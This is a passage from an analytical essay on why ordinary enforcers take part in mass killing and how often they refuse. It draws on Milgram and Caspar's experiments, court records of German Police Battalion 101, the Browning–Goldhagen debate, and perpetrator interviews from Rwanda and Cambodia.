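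Haslam and Reicher (2018) replied in *A truth that does not always speak its name* that the interviewer's questions led participants to defend themselves against a charge of bad behaviour, so they had little occasion to talk about the value of science. They added that most participants defended themselves by saying they had trusted the experimenter, which Haslam and Reicher regard as a sign that participants identified with him.

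Their point about the questions is good. Somebody who has to explain why he kept shocking a screaming man will probably talk about the man before science. Their argument about trust is less convincing, because people trust all sorts of authorities without sharing their cause. An airline passenger trusts the pilot because he assumes that pilots are competent and that somebody checks their competence. If trust counts as engaged followership whatever its source, it is hard to think of an obedient participant who would count against the theory.

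In their rejoinder, *Multiple compliant processes*, Hollander and Turowetz (2018) argue that obedience in Milgram's experiments has several explanations, of which engaged followership is only one. This seems the best reading of the interviews. A quarter of the obedient participants brought up the experiment's importance without prompting, which is too many to dismiss but leaves the obedience of the rest unexplained.

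Kaposi and Sumeghy's 2026 analysis of the tapes makes commitment to science look even less likely as an explanation. Someone who cares about a memory study should want the learner to hear the questions, yet obedient participants often read them out over his screams. Petrova reports that they kept breaking the procedure at a high rate after the learner fell silent, when there were no screams left to drown out. By contrast, several of the people who refused had followed the procedure perfectly until they stopped. A supporter of engaged followership could answer that people under great stress make mistakes even in a cause they believe in, and the tapes can't rule that out.

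### Feeling less responsible under orders

The psychologist Emilie Caspar's work gives some support to Milgram's claim about responsibility. A Lawfare review of her 2024 book, *Just Following Orders*, describes her method. Two women who didn't know each other sat across a table, each wired to a shock generator. One could earn five pence by pressing a button that gave the other a real, painful shock, or press a different button that gave no shock and earned nothing. She chose freely in 60 rounds. In another 60, an experimenter stood beside the table and told her which button to press, usually ordering shocks in half the rounds. Halfway through, the two women changed places.

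A tone followed each press, and the woman estimated the delay between the two. People usually perceive a shorter delay between an action and its effect when they act deliberately than when something moves their finger for them. Caspar's participants perceived a longer delay when they acted under orders than when they chose for themselves. In questionnaires, they also reported feeling less responsible for what they had done under orders.

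These results are a reason to take people more seriously when they say they didn't feel responsible. But the delay also seemed longer when the order was not to give a shock, so the effect isn't specific to doing harm. Caspar didn't ask whether participants thought the experimenter was responsible instead, as Milgram's theory implies. Each woman had also either already received shocks or was about to, which may have made giving them seem fair. Among those who received shocks first, the women who had received more went on to give more.

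A bigger limitation is that very few of Caspar's participants disobeyed. Her results show how people feel while they carry out orders, but that feeling may result from obeying. To show that it causes obedience, researchers would have to find that people whose sense of responsibility drops further are less likely to refuse.

### What a ruler would have to provide

If enforcers obey because a superior has told them to, the ruler's main burden is supervising them. They have little reason to do more than they must when nobody is watching, like Milgram's participants when the experimenter left the room.

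If enforcers obey because they believe in a cause, the ruler has to give them one, which restrains him somewhat. He can probably persuade soldiers that foreign invaders deserve to die. It is harder to persuade them that their neighbours are traitors for demanding bread, and soldiers who stop believing may leave even while he still pays them. But persuasion may not take much. If belief in science is really what moved Milgram's participants, he needed only a laboratory coat, a cover story and the name of a university to persuade them. A ruler can also recruit people who already agree with him instead of converting a whole population.

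A ruler gets more than obedience from enforcers who believe in his cause. Haslam and Reicher argue that conviction makes people work energetically and creatively. Their main example is Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Eichmann worked out the practical details himself, and he even disobeyed his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when he thought Himmler was not committed enough to extermination. A ruler can leave such a man unsupervised for months but may have trouble stopping him.

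Obedience based on trust requires the least effort from a ruler, because an enforcer who assumes that his superiors would never ask for anything monstrous doesn't need to be converted or frightened. Any police force that has behaved tolerably for some years will contain many such people. Their trust lasts only as long as they can believe that nobody is being badly hurt, which gives a ruler good reason to hide his killings from most of his own staff. The clerk who types the lists and the driver who takes prisoners to the station may be able to believe this for a long time, but a man who shoots people at close range cannot.

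## Court records of German police battalions

On 13 July 1942, a battalion of about 500 German policemen drove to the Polish village of Józefów to kill some 1,500 Jews. Their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it, and about a dozen accepted straight away. Unlike many of Milgram's participants, the policemen couldn't doubt that the harm was real, so the massacre is one of the best tests of whether ordinary enforcers refuse to kill when refusing would bring little penalty.

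### The massacre at Józefów

Reserve Police Battalion 101 came from Hamburg and belonged to the Order Police, the uniformed branch of the German police. The American historian Christopher Browning reconstructed its history from court files. In *One Day in Jozefow*, Browning (1991) describes most of the men as civilian draftees whom the army considered too old for the front. Their average age was 39. Over 60 percent were working class, mostly dockers and lorry drivers, and only about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. They had grown up before Hitler came to power, in one of the least Nazified cities in Germany.

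The SS would normally have sent the district's Jews to the death camp at Sobibór, but the railway line was down. Odilo Globocnik, the district's SS and police leader, was anxious to resume the killing, so the battalion was ordered to pick out the young men for a labour camp and shoot the women, children and old people. One lieutenant, who owned a timber business, learned of the plan the evening before and told the major's adjutant that he couldn't take part in shooting unarmed women and children. He was assigned to escort the labourers instead.

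Major Wilhelm Trapp, the commander, told the rest of the men their orders at dawn. With tears in his eyes, he said that he disliked the orders too, but that they came from above. When he made his offer, one man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him until Trapp told the captain to hold his tongue. Another ten or twelve men followed. In a passage from his later book, quoted in LitCharts' *Ordinary Men*, Browning points out that the men had only just learned their task and had very little time to think.

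More of the policemen got out of the shooting during the day. A captain curtly refused several men who asked him for other work, but a sergeant gave guard duty to those who asked him, and around midday he released the older shooters as well. Some men stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. Others deliberately fired past their victims, and officers excused several who plainly couldn't go on. Yet when another sergeant repeated the offer to his own men before they went into the woods, nobody accepted. Browning later estimated that between 10 and 20 percent of the policemen refused or evaded the shooting. The rest continued until dusk, and the officers brought in a second company when the killing fell behind schedule.

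Over sixteen months, the battalion shot some 38,000 Jews and sent another 45,000 to the gas chambers at Treblinka, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Ordinary Men*. Browning says in an interview for the Psychiatry Podcast, *Ordinary Men*, that Trapp's offer remained a standing order throughout the battalion's time in Poland. One vengeful officer still put a man on a firing squad because the man hadn't yet shot anybody, but most of those who wanted to stay out of the killing could. Shock and haste may explain why so few men stepped forward on the first morning, but not the men's participation over the following sixteen months.

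### What the policemen told prosecutors

Almost everything known about these choices comes from West German prosecutors, who questioned 210 former members of the battalion in the 1960s and early 1970s. The men were recalling events from twenty years earlier and could go to prison for a careless answer. Most said they had had no choice. When prosecutors confronted them with other men's accounts of Trapp's offer, they claimed that they hadn't heard it or couldn't remember it, but didn't deny that he had made it. The offer is one of the more trustworthy facts in the files because it ruined the shooters' best defence.

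The interrogations are much poorer evidence of motive. Browning found that the prosecutors hardly asked about antisemitism and that the policemen didn't bring it up. Under West German law, racial hatred was one of the base motives that made a killing murder, so a policeman who admitted to it would have helped the prosecutor prove murder. We should therefore expect the policemen to have kept silent about it whether or not they hated Jews.

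### Browning and Goldhagen

Browning explains the killing mainly by conformity, careerism and habituation. His best evidence comes from the few men who would talk about having had a choice. One said he hadn't wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Another said, "I was cowardly", meaning that he had lacked the courage to refuse. Some who did refuse explained that they had other livelihoods and didn't care about promotion in the police. One was a craftsman with his own workshop. Another was the lieutenant with the timber business, who contrasted himself with two young captains who "wanted to become something". The lieutenant also said he already knew many Jews through his work.

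Habituation helps explain the later killings. The men who had shot all day at Józefów found them much easier, and they drank heavily. In an extract from *Ordinary Men* published in The Montreal Review, Browning distinguishes this habituation from the frenzy of soldiers hardened and embittered by combat. These policemen had left Hamburg about three weeks before their first massacre and had not come from battle.

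Daniel Goldhagen, an American political scientist, studied many of the same files and concluded that the policemen had killed because they thought it was right. He and Browning debated at a symposium in Washington, published as Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier (1996), *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate*. Goldhagen argued that most Germans had long held an "eliminationist" antisemitism, a belief that Jews were so dangerous that Germany had to get rid of them. He thought this belief led to the Holocaust only because the Nazi state activated it, but he rejected peer pressure, career advantage and obedience as explanations for what the killers did.

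His best evidence is behaviour a reluctant man wouldn't show. One member of Battalion 101 testified that officers always found enough volunteers for the firing squads, even at Józefów, and had to leave some of them behind. The men hung photographs of their operations on a wall and ordered copies. In the last weeks of the war, one of Himmler's adjutants told guards marching prisoners from the Helmbrechts camp to stop killing Jews and treat them well. Over the next three weeks the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women. Obedience can't explain these killings, which were against orders, and the choice of victims fits hatred of Jews far better than general brutality.

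Goldhagen also rejected peer pressure as an explanation, arguing that if most of the men had disapproved of the killing, the pressure would have favoured refusal. This is less convincing than it sounds, because a man may dislike a task and still not want to leave it to his comrades, especially if nobody voices his disapproval. Browning cites a policeman who turned down Trapp's offer because he thought he could master the situation, and because the Jews wouldn't escape with or without him. He was thinking about himself, but he must have cared very little about the victims for his own performance to matter more. Antisemitism could therefore have made conformity easier without being the reason he fired.

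Browning responded by looking for people who behaved the same way without a German upbringing, or towards victims who weren't Jewish. In January 1943 some of the battalion's men were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They drove to the village of Niezdów and killed twelve to fifteen elderly Poles, mostly women, although they heard partway through that the policeman was only wounded. They then went back to the cinema. The battalion also included fourteen young men from Luxembourg. A German witness said that Luxembourgers were present at every action of their company. Their own memoirs record every act of dissent they could claim but don't mention Jews at all, and Browning infers that they had killed like the others. He may be right, but he is relying on what the memoirs leave out, and the group was only fourteen men.

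Testimony from Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew, is better evidence because he had no motive to excuse the policemen. He passed as a Pole and worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, Belarus. Three of the thirteen Germans there consistently stayed away from operations against Jews, and nobody bothered them about it. The second in command was an enthusiastic killer. Rufeisen had the impression that the men saw fighting partisans as proper soldiering and killing Jews as something dirty that they preferred not to discuss.

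The two scholars also disagreed about which testimony in the files to believe. Goldhagen rejected any statement in a killer's own favour that no other evidence confirmed, and dismissed Browning's estimate of the number who didn't shoot as baseless. Browning replied with the case of a policeman who told prosecutors in 1964 that he remembered almost nothing. Two days later the man returned uninvited and said that at Józefów he had missed his fourth victim on purpose, run into the woods and vomited. Goldhagen's rule would exclude this testimony. Historians will overstate the killers' eagerness if they discard every claim of reluctance, and understate it if they accept them all.

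Goldhagen seems right that many of the killers were willing and that some enjoyed it. His argument that the vast majority of Germans were ready to do the same is much weaker. He reasons that the policemen were a representative sample of Germans, but what men do after months in a killing unit is a poor guide to what they believed before they joined it. A ruler can find killers on both Goldhagen's account and Browning's, but Goldhagen's requires a population that already shares the ruler's hatred, much as engaged followership would suggest, while Browning's requires only men who don't want to look weak.

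### Kühl's ordinary organisations

In *Ordinary Organizations* (2014), the German sociologist Stefan Kühl argues that Goldhagen and Browning both miss how an organisation uses people whose motives differ. Goldhagen assumes that the policemen shared the goals of the police, while Browning lists several motives without showing how they fit together. Kühl points out that members of state forces such as armies, militias and police carried out more than 99 percent of the killings of Jews. As far as he can tell, nearly all of them stopped killing when they left these forces.

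His explanation is that an organisation doesn't need its members to agree about why they are there. One man serves for the pay and another because the state has conscripted him, but both accept that they will do whatever counts as police work. The regime then only had to make shooting Jews look like police work. Antisemitic lectures helped with this even when the men barely listened, because everyone learned from them what the job now included. The men mostly enforced this expectation on each other without waiting for an officer, and looting, though against the rules, made the work more attractive.

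Kühl's most useful observation for the enforcer check is that policemen who wanted to be excused pleaded weakness, illness or a private scruple. The killing continued without them. At Józefów one man told his lieutenant that he was "very weak" and couldn't shoot. A refusal like that gives his comrades no reason to think the order is wrong and, if anything, suggests that strong men shoot.

The 99 percent figure supports Kühl's theory less than he might like. The state planned the genocide and assigned its own forces to it, so the figure would be about as high if every policeman had been a fanatic. His theory also explains the men who went along more easily than it explains the Helmbrechts guards. He argues, plausibly, that members furthered the killing by taking initiative and breaking rules, but a theory that uses membership to explain both obedience and disobedience is hard to test.

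### What happened to Germans who refused

After the war, the killers constantly said that they had been given orders they could not refuse. In *Those Who Said "No!"*, the American historian David Kitterman (1988) searched judicial archives for Germans who had refused to kill civilians or prisoners of war and found 85 cases. None of these men was killed for refusing. In 49 cases there were no bad consequences, and several of the refusers were later promoted. Most of the others received a reprimand, a threat that was not carried out, or a transfer, often back to Germany. Seven were demoted or denied promotion. Three were sent to combat units as punishment, and one of them died in action.

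Herbert Jäger's German study of 103 cases, published in 1967, had similar results. According to Kitterman's summary, 54 of Jäger's refusers suffered nothing and 35 suffered mild consequences. In the other 14 cases, witnesses originally claimed that the refuser had faced death, a concentration camp or a punishment unit, but in some of these cases the claim proved false or the punishment had another cause. The two studies share many cases, so their totals can't be added together. By 1995 Kitterman had collected 135 cases and still found no deaths, as Deseret News reported in *Not All Died for Trying to Protect Jews*.

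Goldhagen says that nobody has ever found a man whom the SS shot for refusing, though defendants and their lawyers had every reason to look for one. This makes it less likely that these counts are biased by the missing testimony of men who were shot. Kitterman writes, however, that German soldiers and police commonly assumed that disobedience would endanger their lives, and their fear could be real even if it was mistaken. Fear is a much weaker excuse for the men of Battalion 101 and other units whose officers told them they needn't shoot. Goldhagen counted at least nine such police battalions.

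Even so, refusal was rare. Goldhagen puts the number of German perpetrators above 100,000, compared with 135 documented refusals. The true number of refusals must be higher, since a private who avoided taking part by hiding behind a truck left no record. Officers made up 57 of Kitterman's 85 cases, probably because they knew the regulations and whom to appeal to, and also because an officer's refusal was more likely to be recorded.

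Refusal also did little for the victims. Bernhard Griese, who commanded a police battalion, travelled to his headquarters in Königsberg to get a written order that kept his men out of an execution. While he was away, the SS security service shot the 365 Jews. Albert Battel, an army officer in the Polish town of Przemyśl, sent his unit into the ghetto to bring out 80 to 100 Jews. They escaped that round-up, but the SS later forced him to hand over the Jewish workers under his protection. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers*, three company commanders responded differently when a German battalion commander ordered them in October 1941 to kill all the Jews in their areas. One obeyed at once and another reportedly refused. The third ignored the order until it came in writing, then told his sergeant to do it and went to his office.

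Nikolaus Hornig, a police lieutenant and lawyer, was the only man in Kitterman's study who went to a concentration camp. In November 1941 he received orders to shoot 780 Soviet prisoners. He refused and also told his men that shooting defenceless people was a crime and that the law allowed them to say no. None of them took part in the shooting, though they helped to seal off the site. An SS court convicted him of undermining the troops' fighting spirit, and he was in Buchenwald, on an officer's pay, until the end of the war. Browning mentions other men who faced courts martial for encouraging their comrades not to shoot.

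A ruler has more to fear from a lieutenant who explains the law than from a policeman who pleads weak nerves, because the lieutenant can lead a whole platoon to refuse. Most of Milgram's participants quit when they saw two others quit, and the SS seems to have understood the danger. But it didn't always treat the two kinds of refusal differently. A police major in Ukraine kept his whole battalion out of an execution by demanding to see a court's sentence, and nobody punished him. In 1941 an Order Police general named Riege told one of his officers to refuse Globocnik's order to shoot Jews and prisoners. According to his chief of staff, even Himmler agreed that this was not the Order Police's job. Globocnik complained, and within two months Riege had lost his post. The following summer, the Order Police's Battalion 101 was shooting Jews in Globocnik's district.

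### Gas, auxiliaries and the strain of shooting

The strongest evidence that human reluctance did constrain the Nazis is their move from shooting to gas, which some of the men responsible explained that way. Walter Rauff, who oversaw the vans in which the SS killed people with exhaust fumes, testified in 1972 that the shootings had been a heavy burden on the men and that the vans had relieved them of it. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, wrote in prison that he had dreaded mass shootings and was relieved to learn that gas would spare him from them. Both were describing their own crimes after the war, and they had reason to cite concern for their subordinates rather than efficiency.

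A wartime letter is harder to dismiss. In May 1942 August Becker, an SS chemist who inspected the gas vans, warned Rauff that unloading the bodies could do the men immense psychological harm. He added that some commanders wouldn't give the work to prisoners, who might escape. Officials did worry about the strain, then, but these commanders let their men bear it for the sake of security.

This supports the claim that strain was one reason for using gas, but not that it was the main reason, let alone that the killing would have stopped without gas. The death camps needed very few staff, and a camp was easier to keep secret than a pit outside a village. The Nazis had also been gassing disabled patients since 1940, when there were no exhausted firing squads to relieve. Józefów is evidence against a strong version of the claim, because the camps at Bełżec and Sobibór already existed. When trains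 couldn't reach Sobibór, Globocnik went back to using firing squads, and middle-aged reservists with no experience of mass shooting killed 1,500 people in a day. All of the battalion's 38,000 shootings happened after the first gas camps opened.

The SS recruited Ukrainian, Lithuanian and Latvian auxiliaries from prisoner-of-war camps, where millions of Soviet soldiers died, and trained them at a camp called Trawniki. In the later ghetto clearances they usually did the worst of the work, driving people out with whips, shooting those who couldn't walk and packing the trains. Browning attributes their recruitment to a shortage of men rather than a wish to spare German policemen. Globocnik had orders to kill the Jews of his district but no force large enough to do it, and the army needed its soldiers in Russia.

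This division of labor suited the policemen, whatever the SS intended by it. Thirty years later they still couldn't hide their horror at Józefów, where they had done the shooting. They were far more detached about the ghettos they had surrounded while the auxiliaries loaded the trains to Treblinka, and repeatedly told the prosecutors that they had only been in the cordon.

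## Interviews with perpetrators in Rwanda and Cambodia

Researchers in Rwanda and Cambodia sought out perpetrators to ask why they had taken part, whereas the prosecutors who questioned the men of Battalion 101 were building criminal cases and showed little interest in motive. Many of the answers are self-serving, but the Rwandan interviews also show how killing groups formed and what happened to men who stayed out of them.

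### Whom the researchers questioned

On 6 April 1994 somebody shot down the plane carrying Juvénal Habyarimana, the president of Rwanda. His government was fighting a civil war against the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of the descendants of Tutsi exiles. Over the next hundred days, soldiers, militias and ordinary farmers from the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The killing ended when the RPF won the war.

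In 2002, the American political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted killers in 15 Rwandan prisons, picking them at random where he could (Straus 2004, *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*). He chose only men who had pleaded guilty and been sentenced, because they had less reason to lie than men awaiting trial and he could check their stories against court records. But Rwanda gave shorter sentences to those who confessed, and the worst killers tended not to confess. Many of the worst killers had also died or were living in Congo. The men Straus interviewed admitted to killing an average of 0.7 people each.

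Cyanne Loyle, another political scientist, thinks this is a serious flaw in most of the research. She told Science News that the deadliest killers travelled in well-armed bands and then fled abroad, so scholars who interview farmers "have mistaken a sideshow for the main event." Her objection is a good reason not to treat the interviews as evidence about committed perpetrators, but they are still the best source on how a government got farmers to join in.

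Straus also had no comparison group of people who hadn't killed, because his university's ethics board wouldn't let him interview them systematically (Straus 2017, *Studying Perpetrators*). He compared the prisoners with census figures instead, which could show whether killers were unusual but not why one man killed and his neighbour didn't.

For *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* (McDoom 2005), Omar McDoom of the London School of Economics surveyed 296 people in one northern and one southern prefecture, including both prisoners and residents whom nobody had accused. He also studied four small communities closely, where he talked to survivors and killers. Some of the prisoners denied everything and hadn't yet stood trial.

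The most recent interviews are by Emilie Caspar, the psychologist who ran the experiments with the two women and the shock buttons. In 2021 she and her assistants questioned 55 Rwandan men who had served their sentences. *Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide* (Caspar, 2024) reports on 49 of them, excluding five who said they were innocent and one who was drunk at every appointment. The men were recalling events from 27 years earlier. The youngest was 13 when he killed a woman at the request of the group that had caught her.

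### The motives they gave

The men Straus met were ordinary in their age, education and family life, though he had expected monsters with a racist theory of history. He concluded that fear and intimidation among Hutu did more to drive the violence than hatred of Tutsi. Martin Shaw's *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide* (2007) notes that Straus distinguishes the local men who started the killing, who were often reacting to the RPF's advance and the president's death, from those who followed them, most of whom were more afraid of what other Hutu might do to them if they didn't take part.

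Most of Caspar's respondents blamed the authorities. Of the 49 men, 33 said the "bad government" had told them to kill. Ten said somebody had forced them, nine gave the group attack itself as the reason, four wanted loot, and only two said they had killed Tutsi because of their race. Nobody gave both the government and the group as his reason, which Caspar takes as a sign that people differ in which kinds of social influence they respond to. It could equally mean that each man had settled on one story. So many used the phrase "bad government" that it sounds like an explanation Rwandans agreed on afterwards, and it suits both the killers and the government that took power after the genocide.

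McDoom asked people why they had joined night patrols or manned roadblocks, and 57 percent said it was the law or an obligation. A third said they were defending themselves or their country, and 20 percent said they or their families were under threat. When he asked why other people had joined the attack groups, the most common answer was loot, at 40 percent, and only 19 percent mentioned the law. McDoom concludes that people describe their own conduct as forced and everyone else's as self-interested. That is probably right, but the two questions were about different activities. The state did order the patrols, and a man at a roadblock had less chance to loot than a man in an attack group, so the answers should have differed somewhat even if everybody was honest.

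One villager who had not taken part told McDoom that people were forced to go out in the first days but later went voluntarily, because they could get property, and that more turned up when the victim was rich. A change in motive over time fits the rest of the evidence better than any single motive does. A man who first joined out of fear might go back a few days later to loot.

Hatred is hard to measure because it is the motive prisoners have most reason to hide, in Rwanda as in West Germany, so McDoom looked at behaviour. In the north, Hutu and Tutsi rarely married each other, and villagers had been harassing Tutsi since the war began in 1990. In the south they intermarried much more, and five of the 111 perpetrators he counted there had Tutsi wives. Genocide happened in both regions, so longstanding hatred can't have been necessary for it. But McDoom thinks a set of beliefs was necessary.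 Hutu had learned at home and at school that Tutsi had oppressed them until the revolution of 1959, and the government and extremist media told them that an RPF victory would bring that oppression back. Of the Hutu he studied, 85 percent in the north and 65 percent in the south felt their actions had been justified. They would have had little reason to feel that way if they had acted only out of fear of their neighbours.

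Descriptions of the attacks do not always suggest reluctant men either. *Festive Days of Killing*, a study of the sounds of the massacres, argues that the killers' constant noise expressed a new social order they wanted to bring about. A survivor in one of the southern communities McDoom studied hid in a locked room with a baby and heard the attackers drumming and whistling as they killed her husband's family.

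Straus is not satisfied with his own explanation. He writes that fear and pressure explain why a man first went out with a group, but these men killed children and pregnant women, often on several days, and something about their accounts "just does not add up". When he pressed them, some answered that the Tutsi was the enemy and that this was the law. Others said they had lost their minds, or that their hearts had stopped. He doesn't think contempt for the victims explains the killings, because the men said they had seen Tutsi as neighbours, relatives and even mentors.

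### How the killing groups formed

In the southern community of Shyanda, nothing happened for more than two weeks after the president's death. People could see houses burning on other hills but didn't know who was burning them, so Hutu and Tutsi went on night patrol together. Then the burgomaster, who ran the commune, or district, was summoned to a meeting with the new prefect. When he came back, his assistants led villagers on raids against Tutsi homes nearby, under cover of the patrols. On 24 April they drove into Shyanda and demanded to know where the Tutsi were. A local butcher, known for years as an extremist, gathered some men at once. At seven the next morning, a crowd met at the bar, as he had ordered, and split into search parties. Almost all of the 41 Tutsi who died in Shyanda died that day.

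One of the killers told McDoom that he had been drunk and had fallen in with a group of between 20 and 30 people on his way home. About ten carried machetes and about four used them, while the others watched and shouted. Together they killed eight people. Over a hundred villagers helped bury the bodies the next day, to keep the dogs away. Only one of the 210 prisoners in Straus's survey said that he had attacked alone.

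Recruitment followed the way village administrations already called out households for compulsory labour. That may be why, as Shaw notes, men in their thirties were over-represented among the killers and teenagers were not. The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm found in court records that people with a brother or sister convicted of genocide killings were especially likely to have killed too, and McDoom found the same pattern in interviews with 130 Rwandans, according to Science News.

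The American political scientist Lee Ann Fujii studied these ties directly. According to Greenberg's report in *Rwanda*, she wanted to know how people come to kill their neighbours, friends and even relatives. *The Power of Local Ties* (2008), based on long interviews in two rural communities, argues that local leaders recruited men through their male relatives. A man can't easily treat an invitation from his uncle as a request from the government. Fujii also argued that ties within the group then drew hesitant members into the violence.

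In McDoom's account, officials who wouldn't cooperate delayed the killing in their area by about two weeks. In the northern community of Nkuli, where officials had supported violence against Tutsi for years, the killing began the day after the president died. In the south, the prefect of Butare opposed the genocide and the burgomasters under him held back. The central government removed him, and the interim president visited Maraba, a southern community, on 17 April. The burgomaster there changed sides the same day, and attack groups were out within two days. The delay might have saved many people if help had been on the way. McDoom doubts that a braver burgomaster would have achieved much more, since the government would have replaced or killed him.

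Lower-level officials had even less power to stop the killing. In Shyanda, the head of the cell, the smallest administrative unit, asked a group why they were going to kill and loot at a certain house. They told him that his leniency would sabotage their programme and that he was no longer in charge.

Expectations about who would win the war also seem to have influenced people. Straus studied the only commune under government control where no genocide took place. Violence had begun to build there, but it stalled when the RPF arrived in the commune next door.

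### Men who refused, and men who killed and hid people

Many killers said they would have died if they had refused. McDoom's survey gives this only limited support. Groups punished men who stayed at home, but nearly always by fining them or looting their property. McDoom found no case of a Hutu killed for staying out of the attacks, or even for hiding Tutsi. A businessman who told Caspar's team he was innocent said he had paid 21,000 francs to be left alone. A poor farmer might not have been able to afford that.

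Other evidence suggests that refusing could be fatal. Straus writes that the attackers killed Hutu who refused to take part as well as those who belonged to the opposition. One of Caspar's respondents said that his two brothers had died for refusing to join the group attacks, and another said that attackers had killed his father after finding somebody hidden in their home. Convicted men have an obvious motive to say such things, but McDoom's survey covered two of Rwanda's eleven prefectures, and few people there may have refused openly. The most likely reading is that most refusers were only fined or beaten, that some were killed, and that hardly anyone could tell beforehand which would happen. German policemen also overestimated the danger of refusing, but they had officers and regulations to consult, while Rwandan farmers faced a crowd at the door.

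Researchers have studied Hutu who stayed out of the killing less than those who killed. Donà (2017), in *“Situated Bystandership” During and After the Rwandan Genocide*, objects to treating them all as passive onlookers, because staying out meant resisting pressure to join and keeping to a different moral order from the extremists'. Some certainly did resist. McDoom later compared 294 Rwandans and found few statistically significant differences between those who took part and those who did not, but thinks there were differences in character that a sample drawn from prisons couldn't capture.

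The same man could also behave differently from one day to the next. Straus warns that the word "perpetrator" hides this, since some people who killed also hid or rescued others during the same weeks. Fujii explains that their behavior depended on who was with them. A man in a group had to show the others that he belonged, but if he met a Tutsi friend while alone, he might remember their friendship. Groups could be inconsistent too. The men who found the survivor's two children in Shyanda undressed them to see whether they were boys, argued, and let them live because they were girls. The butcher left one Tutsi man alone in exchange for a cow.

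These rescues show that men who had taken part in a massacre could still feel for particular people. But the rescues did little to limit the genocide as a whole, because a Tutsi whom one killer spared could meet a different group of killers the next morning.

### Former Khmer Rouge in Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, ruled Cambodia from 1975 until Vietnam invaded in 1979. About a quarter of the population died. Researchers have found it much harder to learn who did the killing, because almost nobody admits to it.

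Caspar interviewed 60 former Khmer Rouge members in 2023 (her journal article, *Understanding Individual Motivations and Desistance* (Caspar 2024), gives the number as 51). She asked each whether they had hurt anyone under the regime. All 60 said no, including ten who had been soldiers or had guarded prisoners on the way to the execution grounds. Local staff who helped her find former cadres repeatedly told her that particular people had only followed orders. The American anthropologist Alexander Hinton met similar reluctance from a former soldier at S-21, the regime's central prison. Other people told Hinton that the man had killed at least 400 prisoners, and one survivor put the figure above 2,000. According to Caspar, the man himself barely admitted to one or two.

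Incentives probably explain the difference from Rwanda better than memory or shame. A Rwandan prisoner who confessed could go home years earlier. In Cambodia, an international tribunal tried only a few senior leaders, so an ordinary cadre had nothing to gain by talking. His children often knew nothing about what he had done.

Some interviewers have learned more by going slowly. Timothy Williams, a researcher at Marburg University, interviewed 60 former Khmer Rouge cadres, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *Cambodia and the banality of evil*. He told VOA Khmer that he found some of them through his translator, a historian of the movement, and others through researchers and charities. This is a sensible way to reach people who don't want to be found, but the resulting sample can't be used to estimate percentages for cadres as a whole. The film-maker of *S21: The Khmer Rouge Killing Machine*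 spent long hours with guards and torturers inside the old prison. One of them told him that the prisoners "were like pieces of wood", and laughed nervously (Longreads' *Interview with a Torturer*, 2015).

Fear is the main theme of what former members are willing to say. All 40 people who answered Caspar's question about why they had served said they were following orders, and most added that they could have been killed for disobeying. Even a former cooperative leader recalled going to sleep without knowing whether they would wake up alive. Former members reported nearly as much suffering under the regime as did people whom local staff identified as victims. Their fear was much better founded than that of most Rwandan farmers, because the regime killed people for poor work or on mere suspicion, often with their families.

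Status also mattered. The man from S-21 told Hinton that he had killed so that others wouldn't accuse him of being unreliable. In *Why Did You Kill?* (1998), Hinton connected such killings with face and honour: a subordinate who carried out an order in front of his superior rose in the superior's eyes, while one who hesitated lost standing and might come under suspicion. Caspar also cites work by Williams and Rhiannon Neilsen which reports that some cadres killed to win promotion. In an organisation like this, ambition and fear lead to the same behaviour, and a cadre may not have known which motivated him.

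It is less clear how many believed in the cause. Caspar says that many supported the vision of a classless society, and infers from the more than one million deaths that many people must have acted for it. The number of deaths can't show this, because frightened men who don't believe in the cause can kill just as many people.

The Khmer Rouge did try to produce believers, beginning with the young. They broke up families and gave everyone a role, including children. Some members of the medical units, who performed fatal experiments on prisoners and patients, were in their early teens and had no medical training. The historian David Chandler's *Voices from S-21* (1999) describes how S-21's staff were prepared. Most were young men from poor villages. They wrote out their life stories for their superiors, sat through political lessons, and had to criticise themselves and one another at regular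 meetings. Whether or not these meetings changed a recruit's convictions, he learned from them that his comrades were watching him, and he had no safe way to find out whether any of them shared his doubts.

### How readily ordinary people took part

Youk Chhang, a survivor who runs the Documentation Center of Cambodia, has probably studied more former cadres than anyone else. His staff had transcribed 4,000 interviews by the time the Taipei Times (2006) profiled him, and he had come to see the cadres as people much like himself. Straus says something similar of the Rwandan prisoners, and was grateful that he never had to make their choices. Such views can easily lead to the claim that ordinary people readily take part in atrocities.

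The evidence from Rwanda largely supports the claim that the perpetrators, or at least the farmers among them, were ordinary people. They had jobs, wives and children, and many had been on decent terms with the people they killed only a few weeks earlier. But only some of them took part readily. McDoom later estimated that about one Hutu man in five committed an act of violence, so about four in five did not, even though a government, a militia and their own relatives were urging them on. Caspar's interviews give mixed evidence. Eighteen of her 49 respondents said they had stopped on their own at some point, seven of them because they realised it was wrong. But one stopped because he was tired and another because the surviving Tutsi lived too far away, and 33 of the 49 said only the RPF could have stopped them.

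We shouldn't count the four in five as refusers, either. Some were old or ill, and others lived where there were no Tutsi left to attack. Many manned roadblocks, buried bodies or stole property without striking anyone, much like the participants in Milgram's experiment who let someone else press the switch. Most of the men who stayed away from all of it did so quietly, as the German policemen had, and the groups went out without them.

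Cambodian perpetrators did not take part readily, or at least nobody has managed to test whether they did. Of the 35 people who answered Caspar's question about what could have stopped them, 34 said they would not have stopped without the Vietnamese invasion, and several said they had been too afraid to leave. People who work for years under threat of death reveal little about what they would do without that threat. The Khmer Rouge evidently didn't trust them to do the work willingly, since it kept killing its own cadres for as long as it ruled.

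## How many perpetrators mass killing requires

About four in five Hutu men committed no violence during the Rwandan genocide, so the government evidently didn't need them to kill. Rwanda is the best-counted case of mass killing, but scholars' estimates of the number of perpetrators range from under 200,000 to over 500,000, which gives only a rough idea of how many the government did need.

### How Straus counted perpetrators in Rwanda

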